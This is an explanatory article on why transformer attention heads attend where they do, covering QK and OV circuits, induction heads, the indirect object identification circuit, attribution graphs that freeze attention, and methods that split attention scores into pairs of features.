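# Explaining why attention heads attend where they do

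## What an attention head computes

An attention head is a component of the transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all current large language models. It moves information from one place in a text to another. For each word the model processes, the head gives a weight to every word up to that point, then copies information from the places where the weights are large. Researchers can often explain the copying, but the weights are harder to explain. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) write in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* that the field still struggles to answer "why did the model attend to this token?"

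### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that much of this research relies on, the vector has 768 numbers. The model then applies a stack of layers, each of which reads the vector at a position, computes something from it and adds the result back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream at the final position into a number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A token with a higher logit has a higher probability of coming next.

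Because the stream is a sum, researchers can separate it into its parts. The input to layer 10, for example, is the original token vector plus the output of each earlier layer, so any linear calculation on it splits into one term for each of these vectors. Layer normalization complicates this slightly by rescaling the input to each layer, and researchers usually treat its scale factor as a constant.

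Transformers alternate between attention layers, which move information between positions, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process information within a single position (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*). Each attention layer has several heads that run in parallel and independently add their outputs to the residual stream. GPT-2 small has 12 attention layers with 12 heads each.

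### From score to copy

Take the position that is doing the reading, the query position, and call its residual vector x_q. Take a position it might read from, the key position, with residual vector x_k. The head multiplies x_q by a matrix W_Q to get a short vector, the query, and multiplies x_k by a matrix W_K to get another, the key. In GPT-2 small these have 64 numbers each, as Franco and Crovella (2024) set out in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*. The dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of their length, is the attention score:

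score(q, k) = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k / √d_head, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

A function named softmax then turns the scores for one query position into weights. It exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so that the weights are positive and sum to 1, and one position can gain weight only if others lose it:

weight(q, k) = exp(score(q, k)) / Σ_j exp(score(q, j))

The sum runs over the query position itself and everything before it. A mask sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of zero. The resulting set of weights is the attention pattern. Finally the head multiplies the residual vector at each key position by two more matrices, W_V and W_O, adds up the results in proportion to the weights, and writes the sum into the stream at the query position:

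output(q) = Σ_k weight(q, k) · W_OV x_k, where W_OV = W_O W_V

Suppose a toy head's queries and keys have only two numbers each. The query is (2, 1), with the square-root scaling already included, and the keys at three positions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). The dot products give scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The third key matches nothing in the query, but its position still gets 9% of the attention because the exponential of 0 is 1.

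Now suppose W_OV turns the residual vectors at the three positions into (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The head's output is 0.67 × (1, 0) + 0.24 × (0, 1) + 0.09 × (1, 1), or about (0.76, 0.33). Most of this output comes from the first position.

### Two circuits in one head

The four matrices form two pairs with separate roles. W_Q and W_K affect only the attention pattern, and Elhage and colleagues call this pair the QK circuit. W_V and W_O, the OV circuit, affect only what the head writes for a given pattern. In the toy head, changing W_OV would change the output but leave the attention weights at 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Much work on transformers uses this separation by holding the pattern fixed and studying the rest, which is then linear.

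The split between the QK and OV circuits limits what a small model can learn. Elhage and colleagues trained transformers with a single attention layer and no MLPs, and found heads that had learned the phrases "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". The QK circuit makes both "in" and "at" attend back to "keep". The OV circuit, which acts only on "keep", raises the logits of both "mind" and "bay". Because the head cannot represent the three words jointly, it must also make "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely.

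The QK circuit is harder to explain than the OV circuit. The OV circuit maps one vector to another, so a researcher can ask which part of the input produced which part of the output. The QK circuit takes in two vectors and produces a single number, the score. The toy head's score of 2 can't be divided into a share from the query and a share from the key, just as a rectangle's area can't be divided into a share from its width and a share from its height. Lee and colleagues add that the score doesn't show how the two tokens interacted, since a match in grammar, topic or position could produce the same high number.

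### How one head changes where another attends

Heads in later layers read a stream that earlier heads have written to. Elhage and colleagues distinguish three ways for an earlier head to influence a later one. It can change the later head's queries (Q-composition), keys (K-composition) or values (V-composition). The first two change where the later head attends, and the third changes what it copies.

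The toy head can illustrate Q-composition. Suppose an earlier head writes something at the query position that W_Q converts to (0, 2). The query becomes (2, 3), the scores become 2, 3 and 0, and the weights become about 0.26, 0.71 and 0.04. Attention has moved from the first position to the second although the keys and the head's own matrices are unchanged, so examining this head alone would not explain the move.

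Two heads linked by V-composition behave like one "virtual" head, whose attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns and whose OV matrix is the product of their OV matrices. Q- and K-composition do not reduce to a single head in this way, because they feed the output of one head into the softmax of another.

The best-known case of K-composition is the induction circuit, a pair of heads that continues repeated text: having met A followed by B, the model meets A again and predicts B. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, give the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", after which the circuit promotes "sat". It works in this order:

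1. A head in an earlier layer, the previous token head, attends from every position to the one before it and copies what it finds. The stream at "sat" now carries a record that the preceding token was "cat".
2. At the second "cat", the induction head in a later layer forms a query from the current token, "cat".
3. The induction head's keys come from the records that the previous token head wrote. The key at "sat" therefore matches the query, and "sat" gets a high score.
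4. The OV circuit copies "sat" and raises its logit.

A model with one layer cannot do this, because the key at "sat" would contain no information about the word before it. The mechanism does not depend on the meaning of the words. When Elhage and colleagues fed a two-layer model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, its induction heads still attended to the right places. When the current token has not occurred before, these heads attend to the first token of the text and have little effect.

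The role of induction heads in how larger models learn from their context is less certain. Olsson and colleagues argue that induction heads account for most of this learning, with strong causal evidence in small attention-only models but mainly correlational evidence in large ones. The mechanism can also involve more than two heads. A correction to the 2021 paper, which fixed a software bug, reported that two of the induction heads in the two-layer model also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

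### Features and interventions

Once researchers know which head wrote something, they still need to identify what it wrote, and much recent work uses features for this. A feature is a direction in a model's activation space that represents something a person can name, such as "in an acronym". Researchers use features rather than individual neurons because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a trained dictionary of features that expresses an activation as a sum of a few of them plus an error term. A transcoder is trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from the layer's input using a few active features, so it can replace the layer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) studied models up to the size of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku using a transcoder variant whose features write to all later layers.

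Three interventions test whether a head or a feature has a causal effect. Ablation removes a component's contribution. The crude form sets the component's output to zero, but later parts of the model may depend on its usual value, so many researchers substitute an average over other prompts. Patching replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding one from a run on a different prompt, which tests whether that activation carries the difference between the prompts. Steering adds or scales a direction in the activations to change the model's behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues check their circuits in a similar way, by shifting activations along a feature's direction and testing whether the other features and the output change as predicted.

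### The indirect object identification task

In this task, a prompt introduces two people and then names one of them again, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next token is the name that has appeared only once, here Mary. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the task and measured success by the difference between the logits of the two names. GPT-2 small gave the correct name the higher logit on 99.3% of 100,000 prompts.

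The circuit that Wang and colleagues found behind this behaviour has 26 heads, and much of it controls where a few of them attend. At the end of the prompt, "name mover" heads attend to Mary, with an average weight of 0.59, and copy the name to the output. Their OV circuits would copy John just as well. To find out why the heads attend to Mary instead, they patched the paths from other heads into the name movers' queries, using prompts with three unrelated names as the source. Four heads mattered most, and patching them moved the name movers' attention back towards the first John. These "S-inhibition" heads (S for subject) attend from the end of the prompt to the second John and pass on two signals, one about which name to avoid and a stronger one about which position to avoid. The position signal comes from heads that detect the repetition, including induction heads.

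This explains the attention pattern only in part, because it relies on the S-inhibition heads, whose own attention patterns Wang and colleagues list among the things they do not understand. Franco and Crovella describe three drawbacks of patching: it is slow, it usually needs a matching set of altered prompts, and other heads may compensate for the damage. Wang and colleagues ran into the last problem when they ablated all the name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over the copying.

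The task has stayed in use because it is convenient. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it to audit SAE features in GPT-2 small, citing its single-token answer and the existing literature on the circuit.

### Does the pattern explain the output?

An older, separate argument is about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. The weights are easy to display as a heat map over the input, and for years researchers presented these maps as explanations of what a model had done. Jain and Wallace tested this in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), mostly on BiLSTMs (recurrent networks that read a text in both directions) with one attention layer on top. They reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of which words matter, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

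Neither held reliably. The rank correlation between attention and a gradient-based measure of importance, where 1 is perfect agreement, was about 0.4 on a set of movie-review sentences and about 0.1 on a set of newsgroup posts. Jain and Wallace then searched for attention weights that were as different as possible from the real ones but left the prediction almost unchanged, and often found them. For one hostile film review, the model's attention fell on "waste", but moving it to "was" gave the same output, 0.01 on a scale where 0 is negative. Changing the attention did change the prediction in some cases, such as hospital records of patients whom the model classed as diabetic, where a few words determine the classification.

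Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that attention weights are "not a primitive". A trained part of the network computes them, but Jain and Wallace had disconnected that part and set the weights directly, separately for each text. Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that a second possible explanation does not make the first one false. On two news datasets, they found that a model with uniform weights did nearly as well as one with learned attention (0.960 against 0.964 on one of them), so those datasets could not settle whether attention explains a model's predictions.

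In their most informative experiment, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a new model to imitate the original's predictions while attending to different words. It succeeded, which partly supports Jain and Wallace. They then gave the new model's attention weights to a simple classifier that sees each word in isolation. On film reviews, the classifier did worse with these weights, scoring 0.700, against 0.905 with the original weights and 0.863 with uniform ones. The same test on anaemia records showed no difference. They concluded that learned attention does capture something about which words matter, but that people should still be cautious about treating an attention heat map as the one true explanation.

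It is unclear how much of this carries over to transformers. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that the debate mostly concerned classifiers with a single attention mechanism, whereas GPT-2 small has 144 heads, with earlier ones feeding later ones. One of Jain and Wallace's suspicions does carry over, and probably applies more strongly. By the time a head reads a position, the vector there may hold information from many other words, so a weight on the position of "was" may not reflect the word itself.

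Both sides were asking whether the attention pattern explains the output. Why the head produces that pattern is a separate question, and a good answer to the first can leave the second unanswered. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with the induction head. The head's attention to "sat" is a good explanation of why the model predicted "sat". But it attended there because of what another head computed in an earlier layer, and the induction head's pattern doesn't show that the other head exists.

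## What is lost when the attention pattern is held fixed

Researchers who trace a model's computation often set aside the question of why a head attends where it does. They run the model once on a prompt, record every head's attention pattern, and treat those patterns as constants. This is called freezing attention. It makes the rest of the computation much easier to trace, but on some prompts it leaves out the part that most needs explaining.

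### Why circuit tracers freeze attention

Circuit tracing splits a model's output into contributions from individual features. This is simplest when the contributions are linear, meaning that doubling a feature doubles its effect and two features together have the sum of their separate effects. Attention is not linear, because a feature at a key position can change both what a head copies from that position and how much weight the head gives it.

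The toy head from the previous section gave its three positions weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Suppose one feature, with an activation of 1, produces the whole key at the first position, and the head passes that feature on to a later position. The feature's contribution there is 1 × 0.67. If its activation doubles and the pattern is held fixed, the contribution rises to about 1.3. But when the pattern is recomputed, the key doubles too, from (1, 0) to (2, 0), which raises the score from 2 to 4, the weight to 0.94 and the contribution to about 1.9. The other two weights fall to 0.05 and 0.02, so everything else the head carries also changes.

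Freezing removes these side effects. Ameisen and colleagues present it as a way to divide the work into two steps, first explaining what the model does given its attention patterns and then explaining the patterns. Freezing also makes tracing fast. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which applies their method to the Qwen-3 family of open models, reports that tracing one prompt takes seconds on the smallest model and a minute or two on one with 14 billion parameters.

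### Building the local replacement model

The method of Ameisen and colleagues starts by rewriting the model in terms of features, in four steps:

1. They train a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can each write to the MLP output of their own layer and every later one.
2. They put the transcoder in place of the MLPs. Attention still works normally at this stage. In an 18-layer research model, the largest transcoder led to the same top next token as the original on about half of the test prompts.
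3. For the one prompt under study, they add an error term at each layer and position, equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's version.
4. They freeze the attention patterns and the scale factors of layer normalization at their values from the original run.

The resulting local replacement model matches the original model's output exactly on this prompt, because the error terms add back whatever the transcoder missed. That match doesn't extend to other prompts, and it doesn't prove that the two models work in the same way. The only nonlinear step left is inside each feature, which stays at zero unless its total input passes a threshold.

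### Computing an edge

The next step is to draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's token embeddings, the active features, the error terms and the most likely output tokens. An edge from a source feature s to a target feature t shows how much s adds to the input of t:

edge(s → t) = a_s · Σ_p e_tᵀ π_p d_s

Here a_s is the activation of the source, d_s is the vector it writes to the residual stream, and e_t is the vector the target uses to read from that stream. The sum runs over every path p from source to target. A cross-layer feature writes at several layers, so its edge adds up the paths from each of those layers.

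The matrix π_p is the product of the steps along a path. A step that stays in the residual stream leaves the vector unchanged. A step through a head multiplies it by W_OV and by the head's attention weight between the two positions. A path that passes through a single head therefore contributes

a_s · weight(q, k) · e_tᵀ W_OV d_s

The attention weight is one of the factors, so the graph reflects where the head attended. But the weight is a number taken from the recorded run, and the graph doesn't link it to the features that produced it.

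The software computes all the edges into a target at once, without listing the individual paths. It starts from the target's reading vector and runs one backward pass through the model, the same operation that computes gradients in training, with the frozen parts held constant. Because everything between the nodes is linear, the incoming edges add up exactly to the target's input before the threshold. The full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output.

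### What an edge leaves out

An edge computed this way lacks two pieces of information: which heads carried it, and why those heads attended where they did.

The first is missing because the edge is a sum over paths. In a model with 12 heads per layer, a vector can take 13 routes through each attention layer, including the one that skips the heads. Across five layers there are 371,293 combinations, before counting the positions a path might visit. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) says a key limitation of current methods is that dozens of attention components can affect a single edge.

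Sometimes only the identity of the heads explains a model's answer. When Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether the color of a banana is yellow, it answered "Yes", and when they asked whether it is red, it answered "No". In both cases, features on the word "banana" gave strong input to the features behind the answer, and the small differences between those inputs did not explain the opposite answers. The clear difference was that one set of heads carried the edge for yellow and another set carried it for red, which can't be seen when an edge adds all the heads together.

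Ameisen and colleagues show what happens when the reason for attending is missing, using the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The attribution graph has strong edges from "Sally" features on the earlier token to features that promote saying "Sally", and to the output itself. These edges are correct, but they show only that the model said "Sally" because "Sally" was in the text. They don't explain why it copied that word rather than another. The likely reason is that "Aunt" came before "Sally" earlier in the text, as in the induction circuit. Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method might count as a step backwards here, since earlier work on small models had already explained induction.

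In their other example, what the graph leaves out is harder to guess. The prompt asks in what year World War II ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answers B, and the graph traces this mainly to a feature that is active on tokens following "(b)". The graph doesn't show how the model knew that 1945 was right. Ameisen and colleagues manually found three features that seem to mark correct answers, and interventions showed that these matter. They suggest that attention uses these features to find the right option, but describe much of this account as conjecture.

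They report "many cases" in which the missing attention makes their graphs "essentially useless". They also say they chose their published case studies from prompts where attention was not the crux. The success of those studies is therefore weak evidence of how well the method would work on prompts in general.

### Freezing attention during an experiment

Ameisen and colleagues freeze attention when they compute a graph and, as a separate choice, when they test it. To test a graph, they change a feature in the original model while holding every attention pattern at its value from the undisturbed run, so no head can respond to the change by attending somewhere else.

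This makes part of the test too easy. Suppose the graph shows feature A exciting feature B, which excites feature C. Suppressing A will almost automatically lower B, because the experiment uses the same fixed weights as the graph. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that such direct edges are "nearly forced to be confirmed", and that the informative result is whether C also falls.

They also compared the local replacement model with the original by disturbing both in the same way. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The agreement got worse over further layers. They froze attention in both models, so the comparison doesn't show how the original would behave if its attention patterns could change in response.

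Kamath and colleagues found a sign that such reactions matter. On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, they could steer fewer than half as many heads and get the same effect if they froze the attention patterns of all the others. They suspect that the other heads compensate when their patterns aren't frozen, as the backup heads do in the indirect object identification circuit. Freezing can help isolate what one group of heads does, but it can also overstate how much that group matters when the model runs normally.

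Freezing the attention pattern can also hide an effect completely. In the same circuit, the S-inhibition heads work by changing the queries of the name movers. If the name movers' patterns had been frozen, patching that path would have had no effect, and the experiment would have missed the main way these heads control the answer.

### One pattern for every input

Attribution graphs freeze the attention pattern that the model computed for each prompt. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (Li, Tai et al., 2026) went further and gave some heads the same pattern for all inputs. The aim was to make training more efficient, but the results are also evidence about how many heads need a content-based explanation.

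They trained a model with 124 million parameters and 144 heads in the normal way for half of its training. They then measured how much each head's pattern varied across 32 sample texts, and replaced the patterns of the least variable heads with fitted averages. In the fitted version, the weight from position i to an earlier position j depends only on where j is and how far back it lies:

weight(i, j) ∝ exp(α(j) + ρ(i − j))

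The words themselves play no part. The value and output matrices went on training, so what these heads copied still depended on the text.

Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose slightly, by 0.77% with a quarter of the heads replaced and by 2.49% with half. In a model with 1 billion parameters, the increases were 0.51% and 2.03%. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity nearly twice as much when they were picked at random, with the same number in each layer. The heads that qualified were mostly in earlier layers and spread their attention widely. They put 19% of it on the latest 64 tokens, compared with 41% for other heads from a matched mix of layers.

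Heads like these attend where they do because of position. But the small model had half of its training left in which to adapt, so its results don't show that position explains a quarter of the heads in every finished model. When Li and colleagues replaced the same share of heads after training, perplexity rose by 8.2%. In Qwen3-4B, an existing model that they did not train further, replacing 10% of the heads lowered accuracy on five tasks by an average of 0.37 percentage points, and replacing more lowered it further. Perplexity is also an average over all tokens, so a small rise could hide a large loss on a rare behavior.

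The replaced heads still contribute to the model's predictions. Removing the low-variance half of the heads raised perplexity by 3.03%, more than fixing their attention patterns did after the same amount of training text.

### When freezing does little harm

Freezing attention also loses little when the main computation happens after the information has arrived. Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=". Heads bring information about both numbers to the "=" token, where some features combine a final 6 with a final 9 and promote sums ending in 5, while others estimate the rough size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final digit of either number, the last-digit pathway collapsed but the size estimate mostly survived. The graph explains this well because the hard part is combining the numbers rather than finding them.

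For many prompts, the graph explains only part of how the model reaches its answer. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph links "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to their initials, and interventions support those links. But "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by changing attention patterns. If so, the graph is right about the other three words but misses how "National" affects the answer.

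Holding the attention pattern fixed loses the most when the text contains several things the model could copy and the task is to choose among them. In the World War II question, all three letters are available to the model, and it only has to choose one.

### Current tools and a recent application

Holding the attention pattern fixed remains the usual practice. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, an open-source version of the method, and note that its graphs often miss features relevant to attention. A 2025 review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues counted more than 7,000 graphs made on the public website Neuronpedia. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the method to an image generator, again with fixed attention weights, and leaves the causes of those weights to future work as a "separate, harder problem". The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026)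 lists the same gap.

The standard scores for these graphs do not measure how much of the attention pattern is left unexplained. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), for example, compares new transcoders by their replacement score, the share of influence from the prompt to the output that avoids error terms. A better transcoder raises this score by leaving less unexplained in the MLPs. But a graph like the one for "Aunt Sally" could score well without explaining why the heads attend where they do.

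The gap matters in practical work too. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system looks up documents and gives them to a model along with the question, but the model sometimes answers wrongly even when the documents contain the answer. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in Llama-3 8B Instruct using attribution graphs, with the attention patterns and normalization terms fixed at their recorded values. They used three sets of questions that require combining several passages, with 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers from each.

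The graphs for correct answers had longer paths, denser connections and more evenly spread influence than those for wrong answers. Guo and colleagues also mixed useful passages with distracting ones. In the failures, the retrieved text increasingly dominated the answer, while the question had less and less influence. The researchers used these differences to detect errors and to design interventions that corrected some of them.

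Freezing attention limits the explanation but does not undermine the detector, since the recorded weights are part of every edge and a bad choice of passage can leave a trace in the graph. Picking the useful passage over the distracting one is the same kind of choice as in the multiple-choice example. The graph can show that the wrong passage had too much influence, but not why the heads attended to it.

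Some newer tools try to explain why heads attend where they do. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs of the small model Qwen3-1.7B, using a method from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University. The graphs have separate nodes for attention, and for each node they list the pairs of query-side and key-side features that contributed most to its attending from one position to another.

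## Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

An attention score is a product of a query and a key, so researchers can divide it among pairs that each combine one part of the query with one part of the key, but not between the query and the key themselves. Kamath and colleagues use features as the parts and call the result QK attribution. Other researchers had tried the same expansion earlier, but Kamath and colleagues connected it to attribution graphs, so that someone who finds an important edge can look up which features drew the head's attention there.

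### Multiplying out the score

The method starts with an SAE trained on the residual stream. It rewrites the vector at the query position as

x_q = Σ_i a_i d_i + b + e_q

Here a_i is the activation of feature i and d_i is its direction. The bias b is a fixed vector that the SAE adds to every reconstruction, and the error e_q is whatever the SAE missed. The key position has the same directions and the same bias, but its own activations and its own error:

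x_k = Σ_j c_j d_j + b + e_k

The next step is to substitute both sums into the formula for the score. With M standing for W_QK / √d_head, multiplying out gives

score(q, k) = Σ_i Σ_j a_i c_j · d_iᵀ M d_j + Σ_i a_i · d_iᵀ M b + Σ_j c_j · bᵀ M d_j + bᵀ M b + (terms containing e_q or e_k)

These terms add up to the score exactly. Since each side has three kinds of part, there are nine kinds of term:

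| | Key-side feature | Key-side bias | Key-side error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query-side feature | A match or mismatch between two things a person can name | The same shift for every key | Unexplained on the key side |
| Query-side bias | A standing preference for certain keys | A constant | Unexplained on the key side |
| Query-side error | Unexplained on the query side | The same shift for every key | Unexplained on both sides |

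The feature-feature terms are usually the interesting ones. Each is the product of two activations and a coefficient, d_iᵀ M d_j. The coefficient depends only on the model's weights and the dictionary, so it is the same for every prompt, while the activations change with the text. A negative term means the pair reduces attention to that key.

The terms in the middle column have little effect on where the head attends. Apart from differences that normalization introduces, they add the same amount to every key's score, which leaves the softmax weights unchanged. A term that pairs the query-side bias with a key-side feature does affect attention, because it favors some keys over others whatever the query position contains. Kamath and colleagues found such terms in heads with a general tendency to attend to names.

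The number of terms grows quickly with the number of active features. With 50 active features at each position, a single head has 2,500 feature pairs for one pair of positions. Kamath and colleagues sort the terms by size and inspect the largest, with a description beside each feature.

### A head with two reasons to attend

Suppose a text has mentioned "Aunt Mary Sue" and now ends with "Aunt Mary". A toy head has two features active at the final "Mary", one for the word itself and one for being part of an aunt's name. On the key side, one feature marks a token that follows "Mary" and the other marks an aunt's name. The coefficients are:

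| | Key: follows "Mary" | Key: aunt's name |
|---|---|---|
| Query: "Mary" | 4 | 0 |
| Query: aunt's name | 0 | 1 |

If every active feature has an activation of 1, the key at "Sue" scores 4 + 1 = 5, because it has both key features. "Sally" is an aunt's name elsewhere in the text, but it doesn't follow "Mary", so its key scores 1.

The rank of this table is the number of independent matches needed to build it. In a table of rank 1, each query feature has one strength, each key feature has one strength, and every entry is the product of the two. With strengths of 2 and 1 on both sides, the table becomes:

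| | Key: follows "Mary" | Key: aunt's name |
|---|---|---|
| Query: "Mary" | 4 | 2 |
| Query: aunt's name | 2 | 1 |

The table still contains the 4 and the 1, but the head can no longer make the two matches independently. "Sally" now scores 3, because the query feature for "Mary" raises the score of any aunt's name. No choice of strengths keeps the 4 and the 1 while giving zeros in the other two corners, so a head needs a table of rank 2 to make the two matches independently.

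Kamath and colleagues found this pattern in Claude 3.5 Haiku on a similar prompt. Both matches contributed strongly and the cross terms did not, so they estimated the rank to be at least 2, though they call even that picture a dramatic oversimplification. In GPT-2 small, a head's rank can be at most 64, because its queries and keys have length 64.

The example also shows why the pairs matter and not just the features. If a researcher listed only the total of each feature's terms, all four features would look important in both toy heads, and the difference between the heads would be hard to see.

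### Normalization

The derivation so far leaves out layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of the residual vector's numbers and divides by a measure of their spread. Subtracting the mean is linear, so it can be applied to each feature separately, but the spread depends on all the features together.

In the normalization step, *DifFRACT* recomputes the mean but keeps the divisor at its recorded value, as attribution graphs usually do. Kamath and colleagues similarly pass each feature's direction through a linear version of this step before multiplying out, and add any constant from it to the bias. The terms still add up to the true score on that prompt. But this split can't show how a feature shrinks the contribution of everything else by making the whole vector larger.

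Fixing the divisor also requires a prompt. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, wanted to compute the coefficients from the weights alone, so they normalized each feature as if it were the only thing in the stream. To check whether this distorted the results, they compared the scores with unnormalized ones for 128 heads in Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. The rankings of features agreed closely, with average correlations between about 0.88 and 0.99 depending on the layer. The choice between these two shortcuts therefore makes little difference to the rankings, but Liu and Deng did not measure how close either one comes to the normalization that the model applies to real text.

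Their ablation experiments are better evidence that the coefficients are meaningful. They used the weights to pick query-side features that should concentrate a head's attention on a few key features, and key-side features that should attract attention from many queries. They then removed each feature on the prompt where it was most active, and compared the effect with removing another feature of similar size at the same position. Removing the query-side features changed the predicted head's attention more than the control did in 93% to 100% of cases, and removing the key-side features did so in 88% to 98%. The effect is probably weaker on ordinary prompts, where these features are less active.

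### Finding the heads behind an edge

QK attribution explains one head at one pair of positions, so a researcher first has to know which head to examine. To identify it, Kamath and colleagues use head loadings, which give each head's share of an edge in the attribution graph.

The number of paths between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. Kamath and colleagues avoid this problem by placing features at every layer. Each edge then spans only one attention layer, so no path along it can pass through more than one head. Several heads in that layer can still contribute to the same edge.

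Kamath and colleagues tried three ways of doing this. The first replaces the attention layers with multi-token transcoders, which are sparse and whose features travel through combinations of heads rather than chains of them. The second keeps the transcoders for the MLPs and adds SAEs trained on the output of each attention layer. In both, reconstruction errors build up from layer to layer until error terms dominate the attributions. They therefore chose the third, which trains SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and measures how features in one layer affect features in the next.

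This choice gives up one of the main advantages of transcoders. The MLPs stay in the graph in their original form, so an edge that runs through one is no longer linear. Its value is based on a gradient, which describes the effect of a small change on the prompt being analyzed. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that such attributions may be hard to interpret or may not apply to other prompts.

An edge between features in adjacent layers has three parts: one that passes through the heads, one that passes through the MLP and one that stays in the residual stream. The part that passes through head h is its loading:

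loading(h) = a_s a_t · (v_tᵀ O_h V_h v_s) · weight_h(p_s, p_t)

Here a_s and a_t are the activations of the source and target features, and v_s and v_t are their directions. The matrices V_h and O_h are the head's value and output weights, so the expression in parentheses measures how well the head turns the source feature into the target feature. The last factor is the head's attention from target position p_t to source position p_s.

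Suppose a_s is 2, a_t is 1, and two heads carry the edge. For the first head, the expression in parentheses is 0.5 and the attention weight is 0.9, so its loading is 0.9. For the second head, the expression is 2 and the weight is 0.05, so its loading is 0.2. The first head accounts for most of the edge, even though the second would copy the feature four times as strongly if their attention weights were equal. The researcher would therefore examine the first head by listing the feature pairs that contribute to its attention score at those two positions.

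*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* finds the heads that contribute to an edge without adding features at every layer. It computes the edge normally and again with all paths through one head blocked, then takes the difference as that head's contribution. This works on graphs with transcoders. But a path through two heads disappears when either is blocked, so the method counts it twice, and the contributions can add up to more than the whole edge.

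It is also slow, taking several hours per graph in GPT-2. The researchers reduced this to minutes by training the model further with a penalty on attention, until only 0.22% of the connections between positions remained in use. The model's average prediction error rose only slightly, from 3.48 to about 3.50. Across ten graphs, the retrained model needed 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of an edge. But those explanations apply to the retrained model, and the original may compute the same answer differently.

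### Separating the usual from the specific

The expansion of Kamath and colleagues uses the same bias at every position. Much of a head's usual behavior depends on position, so this makes it hard to separate what the head does on any text from what it does because of a particular text. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) instead computes the average residual vector at each position over a whole dataset, then uses features to describe only how a particular text differs from that average. The features come from a crosscoder, which is similar to an SAE but uses one set of features for many layers.

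Write μ_q and μ_k for the averages at the two positions, and s_q and s_k for the parts specific to the text. If the crosscoder's error is set aside, along with any constants in the query and key calculations, the score splits into four terms:

score(q, k) = μ_qᵀ M μ_k + μ_qᵀ M s_k + s_qᵀ M μ_k + s_qᵀ M s_k

The first term depends only on the two positions. It shows, for example, whether a head normally attends to the whole text or only to the last few tokens. This term presumably dominates in the heads that Li and colleagues could replace with a fixed pattern. The second term picks out tokens the head tends to attend to whatever the query is, much like the bias-feature terms above. The third is usually about the same for every key, so the softmax cancels most of it. Only the fourth depends on a match between the text's content at the two positions.

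The fourth term then expands into feature pairs as before. In the paper's example, from a small model trained on children's stories, one pair is much stronger than all the others. The researchers describe the interactions as quite sparse in general. If so, a short list of pairs could approximate a head. More broadly, they want to use such descriptions to prove mathematical bounds on a model's performance. They have not yet done this for attention, because they have not dealt with layer normalization or with what the heads copy.

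### From pairs to rules

A QK attribution applies only to one prompt. In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) tried to turn feature pairs into rules that would apply to any text. They trained SAEs on the output of every head in GPT-2 small, then searched for combinations of input features that switch each output feature on or off.

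They give every combination two numbers, both computed from the weights. The attention score, which is the coefficient from the derivation above, measures how strongly a query feature and a key feature match. The value score measures how strongly the head, when it copies the key feature, activates the output feature. These lead to three kinds of rule:

- **Skip-gram rules** combine a high attention score with a positive value score. One feature in the first layer becomes active when "If" appears and "then" comes later, with any words in between.
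- **Absence rules** involve a second key feature that attracts even more attention but has a negative value score. One feature is active at the end of web addresses, on "com" after "://", but a "twitter" in the text draws attention away and suppresses it.
- **Counting rules** depend on how often something occurs. Another first-layer feature tends to be more active when the word "games" has appeared several times.

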